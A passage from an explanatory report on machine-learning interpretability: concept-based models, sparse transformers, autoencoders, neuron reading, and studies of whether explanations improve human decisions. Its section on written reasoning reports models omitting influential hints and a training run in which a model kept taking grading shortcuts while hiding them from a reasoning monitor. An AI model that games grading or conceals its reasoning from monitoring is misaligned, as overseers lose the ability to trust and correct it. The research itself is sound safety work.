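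Even a strict bottleneck explains only the last step. The bank could tell an applicant that the network had found missed payments, but not how it had recognised them in the transactions.

### A language model built around concepts

Language models produce text about almost anything, so a few concepts are not enough. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around a much larger set. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They trained a program to recognise these concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

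The model has a concept module between its main network and the final layer, which scores each possible token. The module makes every score an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

For example, if a word scored 5.0, with 3.0 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder, the named concepts would account for 60% of the score. A developer can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

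Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so text with hidden words is normal input for it. Researchers can therefore hide a word and measure the effect without damaging the text in the way that makes the ERASER scores unreliable.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation, to measure how much the module reduces performance. They report a small loss that stayed constant as scale increased. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately, and more of each score came from concepts instead of the remainder. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and its share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

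Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in amount of training. The experiments with and without the module are better evidence, although the team that built the model also chose the measures of interpretability.

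These results weaken the case for a general trade-off between capability and interpretability. But most of Steerling-8B's parameters are in the main network, which determines which concepts apply, and the sum does not explain how the network determines this. The model also attributes its outputs to input words and training data, which explains more of its behavior but does not describe the intermediate steps.

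### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make those steps readable too. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

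The researchers then looked for circuits, meaning the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with every other part fixed at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in this circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

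The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Such an explanation makes it possible to predict mistakes. Another circuit works out how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Lee and colleagues want interpretations to yield falsifiable claims like this one.

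In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, because training has more possible connections to choose from. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost capability by using a larger model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. If energy use rose in proportion, a short chatbot answer that now takes 0.34 watt-hours would take 34 to 340 watt-hours. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

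The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained neurons that served several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

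Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal values. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and they call the results preliminary.

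### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on explaining large language models starts with a network that is already trained. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons.

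A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It takes the list of values inside the language model at one point, *x*, and rebuilds it as a sum:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of values that may correspond to a concept, each *a* is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the difference between *x* and *x̂* while keeping most of the strengths at zero. There can be millions of patterns, but only a few are active at once, so a researcher can name a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it.

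The reconstruction is imperfect. To measure how much it misses, researchers replace *x* with *x̂* and let the language model continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Circuits that span several layers need several autoencoders, which could reduce performance further. Bushnaq's estimate, made in a forum comment, was based on extrapolation, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda warned in a reply that such conversions to training computation are difficult. But OpenAI reported a similar figure for GPT-4 in 2024, about a tenth of the original computation.

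Papers can make the loss in performance look small by reporting it on an ordinary scale. A language model's prediction error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token. When the error rises from 1.5 to 2.0, this probability typically falls from about 22% to 14%. Bushnaq points out that the same increase matters much more for a good model than for a poor one, because the last improvements take the most computation.

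A company can keep using the original network, with its full accuracy, and use the autoencoder separately to explain it. The performance lost when the autoencoder is inserted into the network then indicates how much of the network's working the explanation has missed.

### Testing a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for circuits. Let F(M) be the performance of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit alone.

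- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: the two stay close when researchers remove any set of the circuit's parts from both.
- Minimality: every part of the circuit makes a difference, at least once certain other parts are gone.

The earlier model, which adds the same 0.40 for savings, a guarantor or both, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose an applicant has savings, a guarantor and a clean record, and a different part of a network detects each one.

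| Parts in use | Score | Score without the savings part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Savings and clean record | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Savings, guarantor and clean record | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two-part circuit is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the guarantor part, which does the same job as the savings part. In the larger circuit, the guarantor part looks unnecessary while the savings part is present. Once the savings part is gone, removing the guarantor part lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.40, so the guarantor part belongs in the circuit. Removing a part that detected the brand of the applicant's phone would never change the score, so a circuit that included it would not be minimal.

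Gao and colleagues tested their circuits for faithfulness by checking that each circuit could do its task on its own. They also removed each circuit from the full network and found that performance fell severely. This tests only one case of completeness, since a full test would remove every possible set of the circuit's parts, and a circuit with 12 parts has 4,096 such sets.

### Reading individual neurons

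In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up too early on interpreting individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined the examples that had persuaded many people, Cammarata included, that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. The best known is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

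Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves seem to have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

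Other studies support parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's workings about as sparsely as autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

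Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well a written description can stand in for a neuron. They switched a neuron off, had another model simulate its strong activations from the description, and put the simulated values back. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Replacing a neuron with its description therefore loses about a quarter of its effect, and these losses could add up if many neurons were replaced.

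They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the neurons behind one token in the largest model.

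*Media Monitor* cites harsher critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

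Reading neurons does not change the network, so it does not reduce accuracy, but using them as tools can. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, although they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

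Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This takes extra computation, but it often improves the answer, and anyone can read the reasoning. However, the text may not describe how the model reached its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

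Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. Later in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models almost always disclosed hints that were too complicated to use without written reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to difficult steps than to simple influences. A bank using a language model to assess applicants would worry about simple influences as well as difficult steps, since an applicant's name could affect the model's assessment without any reasoning.

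A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning, but does not show that it hides anything in normal use.

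### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that only works on the test cases.

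Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.7 points on average and a shortcut earns 1, minus 0.5 if the model mentions it in its reasoning. A disclosed shortcut then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but an undisclosed one still earns 1. Training favours whatever earns most, so it can teach the model to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning rather than stop using it.

The results that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fit this pattern. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned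 shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

The wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

### Where the cost falls

| Approach | Accuracy | Computation and labour | What the explanation leaves out |
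|---|---|---|---|
| FICO's latent features | Very similar, according to FICO | Repeated training of small networks | How many neurons combine |
| Strict concept bottleneck | Often lower | Labels for every concept | How the network recognises concepts |
| Steerling-8B | Small, fixed penalty | Labels for over a trillion tokens | Unnamed concepts and most steps before the concepts |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Lower at the same size | 100 to 1,000 times as much for equal ability | Little, on the simplest tasks |
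| Sparse autoencoder used separately | Unchanged | Training a second network | Whatever it fails to rebuild |
| Individual neurons | Unchanged | Describing and testing the neurons | Weak activations and most interactions |
| Written reasoning | Often higher | Longer outputs | Influences the model does not mention |

Developers can often recover the accuracy a network loses when made explainable, either by adding unnamed concepts to a bottleneck, which leaves less of the model explained, or by enlarging a sparse model, which takes more computation. A claim that explainability has no drawbacks therefore needs checking against accuracy, completeness of explanation and computation. FICO's claim lacks a published accuracy figure, and Steerling-8B has a small performance penalty but explains only its final step exactly. Weight-sparse models give the most complete explanations, but they are still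 far too small and require far too much computation to replace the language models that people use.

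## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Lists of principles for responsible machine learning include explainability partly in the hope that people who understand a model will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments offer only limited support for this. On average, people do little better with explanations than with a model's predictions alone, and some explanations make them worse at noticing errors. The clearest gains come from tasks where people can quickly check an explanation against something in front of them.

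### A transparent model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

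People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The test also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the model's coefficients had the information needed to spot the mistake, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see them. The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to match typical US homes.

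The likely cause is information overload. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. A bank could copy this by asking loan officers to form a view of each application before they see the score.

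People who saw all eight of the model's coefficients were the worst at predicting its output, whereas the fullest explanation had worked best in Kulesza's small study of a music recommender.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep professionals from being misled by a bad model. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. Everyone saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

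| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

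One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age that are irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these explanations to look obviously wrong and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so doctors on a ward might behave differently.

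### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, such as missing components. They all saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI system. The only difference between the two groups was that one also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

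Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faultless and defective boards, was 96.3% for workers with heat maps and 88.6% for those with only the score. Workers with heat maps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the other group. They took no longer, and 73% of them did better than the AI system alone.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The groups with and without heat maps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms.

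Overall accuracy hides an important difference between the two experiments, which appears when correct and incorrect predictions are separated:

| Participants | Followed correct predictions | Overruled wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 50.8% |

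The heat maps helped factory workers tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Radiologists with heat maps agreed with the AI system more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The figures for wrong predictions are less certain than those for correct ones, because the system's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays.

People can make more accurate decisions by agreeing with a model more often, even if their judgement doesn't improve. Suppose a model predicts the outcome of 80% of loan applications correctly, and a loan officer accepts 70% of its predictions at random. The officer will be right 62% of the time. If a persuasive explanation leads the officer to accept 80% of the predictions, still at random, that figure rises to 68%. An experiment that included only correct predictions would show a larger gain, from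 70% to 80%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation because it tested only correct advice.

Senoner, who is chief executive of the company EthonAI, also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Please explain it to me! How modern data analytics enables better decisions* (2024), Senoner uses the factory experiment to argue that AI for decision-making should be explainable. However, the team registered its hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

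### Why the results differ

One plausible reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A heat map on a circuit board marks a particular spot, which the worker can compare with a picture of the faultless board and usually see whether there is a defect. Online participants with no experience of the work gained 6.3 percentage points from the same heat maps, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7, which suggests that having a picture for comparison mattered more than expertise.

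The clinicians had a harder task. They could tell from a highlighted bone that the model was using the wrong evidence, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. They had to work out what the heat map meant, disregard the prediction and make the diagnosis unaided. The apartment model was also hard to check, because a list of coefficients does not draw attention to an unusual layout. People did better when the researchers pointed out the layout.

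This reason remains a hypothesis because no single experiment compared all these conditions. The studies also involved different kinds of error, since the factory system made occasional mistakes while those of Jabbour's biased models were systematic. Heat maps that reliably locate defects could greatly help an inspector but be useless for discovering that a model relies on a patient's age.

A loan officer can likewise check the explanation "two missed payments in March" against the applicant's bank statements easily. If the explanation is "missed payments, 0.30", the officer has nothing to look up and would need data on thousands of other borrowers to check whether 0.30 is reasonable.

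### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given both predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but they outperformed people given predictions alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, adding explanations with that effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

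Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The estimated effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These studies measured whether people classified cases correctly, so they do not show whether counterfactual explanations help a refused applicant decide what to change.

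*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better by itself, and providing an explanation made no significant difference.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than whether the AI gave explanations. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. If a bank's model predicts repayment better than its loan officers do, letting the officers overrule it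 could therefore make decisions less accurate, with or without explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found a possible exception. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both explanations and the correct answer after each case, the combination did better by 0.30, although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

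Feedback might teach people which explanations accompany bad predictions. But only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people who received it with otherwise similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies could explain any difference in results. Lenders would also find feedback hard to provide, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and will never learn whether a refused applicant would have.

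### People respond differently

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten UK clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with images from the model's training reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. These averages can conceal large differences between individual clinicians.

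Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but nothing known beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. The explanations made clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the model. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

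A larger study of brain scans had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Whether explanations produce warranted trust is also uncertain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in systems that made many errors. But in some studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. A hospital that measured only trust could mistake this for an improvement.

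### Explanations in conversation

Language models can put an attribution into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, which should make explanations easier to understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested such interfaces, including one run by a language model. People who had explanations reported more trust and better understanding, but they also relied too much on the AI system. The researchers think the increased trust and reported understanding partly explain this overreliance. People who objectively understood the features better performed better, so the problem may be people's feeling that they understood.

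The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* showed a similar risk. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader a way to check it.

### Explanations for people who are refused

Loan officers and clinicians use explanations to judge a prediction. Refused applicants need them for other purposes, such as deciding what to do next, and there is much less evidence about how well explanations serve those purposes. US lenders have long had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) lists some that official guidance suggests, including "limited credit experience" and "length of employment", which an applicant cannot change quickly. It also cites analysts who argue that people can rarely act on these notices.

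Incomplete explanations can also mislead people. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations that language models write for refused requests, including applications for public benefits. It warns that an applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. It recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions include every reason, or at least indicate that there is more than one.

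The loan formula can produce the same result. Someone with a low income, high debt and missed payments scores 0.30. If the bank mentions only the debt, the applicant may spend two years paying it off, score 0.40 and still be refused. A clean payment record as well would raise the score only to 0.50, and nobody on a low income can reach 0.60. The bank's explanation would be faithful but incomplete, which would make it bad advice.

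*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* used language models in place of human readers, so it cannot show how often real applicants would make this mistake. It also identifies a case for saying less when a computer system refuses someone access to a file, because a full list of reasons could help an attacker find a way in.

### What people say they want

Members of the public generally want AI systems to be interpretable, but many would give up some interpretability for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people considered interpretability most important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. In those same situations, however, people prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between the two.

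Two UK citizens' juries, which van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021, preferred accuracy to explanation for medical decisions but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. A patient benefits directly from a correct diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant may also want to know how to do better next time or whether the process was biased. A refused loan seems closer to a rejected job application, although the juries did not consider lending.

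Professionals also see more need for explanations in some situations than in others. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse said a difficult pneumonia diagnosis needed a more detailed explanation than the choice of a patient's bed. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff.

The explanations people ask for may not help them. In the first apartment experiment, participants said they were more confident in the simple, transparent model than in the complex black box, but they followed both equally closely.

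### The case for relying on tested accuracy

If explanations do so little for the people who use them, an organisation might do better to put its effort into testing. London argued in 2019 that careful evidence of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works. In his view, medicine already relies on evidence that a treatment works when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience had shown that it did.

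Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can be justified in trusting a black box if the process that produces its results is reliable, which they can establish through testing, expert knowledge and the system's record of success. They added that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do, since that also depends on the patient's values.

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks whether anyone can verify the output independently. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy. The biopsy gives the doctor control over the diagnosis, so Robbins sees no ethical need to explain the classification. An explanation might still help researchers, because an unexpected feature could suggest a new hypothesis about skin cancer.

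In the biopsy example, the doctor may not order a biopsy if the algorithm wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, and then nobody will discover the mistake until the cancer has grown. The factory experiment suggests that explanations can help even when people are able to verify predictions. Workers could check every prediction by looking at the board, but they had only about ten seconds for each one, and an explanation that showed them where to look made their checks much more successful.

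Robbins thinks explanations are most needed for outputs that nobody can verify, such as the choice of the best job candidate or the refusal of a loan. But Robbins argues that post hoc methods cannot meet this need because they translate patterns that people cannot put into words, so nobody can judge whether the translation is accurate. This objection is too broad, because a bank can check a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model with the changed inputs, even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

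### Where tested accuracy falls short

A test measures a model's accuracy on the cases in the test, but that accuracy can fall when conditions change, a problem called data shift. Senoner and colleagues mention that dust or different lighting can cause errors in a factory, and a lender's model may do badly in a recession if all its training data came from good years. Continued testing can miss some errors because a lender learns about repayment only from people it lent money to. If the model began wrongly refusing a new group of applicants, the repayment records would not show it.

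Tests can also share a model's bias. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers on Jabbour's study, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Suppose 100 women have the condition but their records show it for only 70. A model that reproduces the records exactly will seem perfect in a test even though it misses 30 women, and more testing on the same records won't reveal the error.

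Explanations can expose such problems. Doctors studying the additive model of pneumonia noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study, who were diagnosing one patient after another, missed a bias that the researchers had made as obvious as they could. Data shift and hidden bias are therefore better reasons to give explanations to auditors, who have time to investigate, than to busy users in the hope that they will catch a faulty model.

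An applicant's right to contest a decision is a reason to explain it, however accurate the model is overall. If a bank refuses 30,000 people and is right about 95% of them, it is wrong about 1,500. Its average accuracy does not help any of those 1,500 people show that their refusal was a mistake. European law, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it, already entitles people to an explanation that helps them challenge an automated decision.

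The reasons for a prediction also matter when it is correct. US credit notices are partly meant to discourage discrimination, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could defeat this purpose by giving a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. An accuracy test would not detect the deception, and the notice could still seem plausible, so this argument supports only faithful explanations.

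Robbins replies that even a faithful list of features may hide discrimination, because a model can infer race from a combination of name, address and other facts that nobody recognises as a substitute for race. An applicant who read "address" in a refusal letter could suspect this but would struggle to prove it. Robbins recommends avoiding black-box models wherever people must be able to interpret the decision.

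## How to choose a model when the criteria conflict

Robbins would rule out black boxes for loan decisions. An organisation that wants to weigh accuracy against explanation can instead set a minimum for each criterion, put the criteria in a strict order of priority, or combine them into a weighted score. Each of these rules depends on a judgement about how much the criteria matter, and that judgement is easiest to overlook in a weighted score.

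### Three models and three rules

Suppose the bank has trained three models and scored their explanations from 0 to 1 by some measure it trusts.

| Model | Accuracy | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.5 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. A model with an accuracy of 0.87 and an explanation score of 0.7 would not be on it, because B is better on both. The bank can discard such a model without deciding which criterion matters more, but it still has to choose among the rest.

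If the bank used minimum thresholds, it might require an explanation score of at least 0.7 and then choose the most accurate model that passes, which is B. If it required 0.9, it would choose A. If it required 0.7 for explanation and 0.885 for accuracy, no model would pass.

Under a strict order of priority, the second criterion only breaks ties on the first. A podcast summary from PeopleReign gives Zoldi's priorities as "explainability first and performance second". Taken literally, that rule selects A, even if A's accuracy fell to 0.60. Zoldi probably meant something looser. A looser rule, close to Rudin's approach, is to keep every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best and then choose the most interpretable. This selects B with a margin of 0.02 and A with a margin of 0.03. The rule suits cases like the RAISE benchmark, where networks predicted almost equally well but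 differed in explanation quality.

For a weighted score, the bank chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = *w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × explanation score

| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.851 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.871 | B |
| 0.99 | 0.861 | 0.879 | 0.886 | C |

A wins at any weight below about 0.909, B wins between about 0.909 and 0.968, and C wins above that. Few directors would have a firm opinion on whether the weight should be 0.95 or 0.97, yet that difference decides between B and C. They could more easily discuss the trade-off it implies. Per 100,000 applications, C makes 1,000 more correct decisions than B, but its explanation score is 0.3 lower. Choosing 0.97 means judging that the extra correct decisions are worth the lower explanation score. C's winning score of 0.878 does not, by itself, show that anyone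 made this judgment.

Suppose that A takes 5 milliseconds per decision, B takes 20 and C takes 400, and that the bank has to answer within 50. That rules out C, and B scores higher than A at every weight above 0.909. Efficiency often works better as a limit than as another term in the sum. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, gives the example of a system that detects intruders in a computer network, whose warnings are useless after a certain time, however accurate they are. A weighted sum could let high accuracy make up for a late warning.

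### How rescaling changes the winner

Developers often rescale the scores on each criterion from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best before adding them together. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) does this to combine language models' F1 scores with comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for their explanations, using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Rescaling the scores changes what a weight means. With equal weights, A wins easily on the original numbers, scoring 0.93. After rescaling, B wins with 0.63, while A and C get 0.50 each, because small differences in accuracy now count as much as large differences in explanation.

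The result can depend on a model that nobody would use. Suppose the bank adds a fourth candidate with an accuracy of 0.70 and an explanation score of 0.5. It is no better than C on either criterion, but it widens the range of the accuracy scale, so the differences in scaled accuracy among the other three shrink. A now wins with 0.92, and B falls to second with 0.77.

### ComplAI

Researchers have built weighted scores of this kind into software. De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, rate a model from 0 to 100 on up to five aspects and add the ratings with weights that the user sets:

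- Explainability is high if changing only a few features is enough to reverse the model's outputs.
- Robustness is the average distance from a case to the nearest one with a different output.
- Performance is accuracy or another measure that the user selects.
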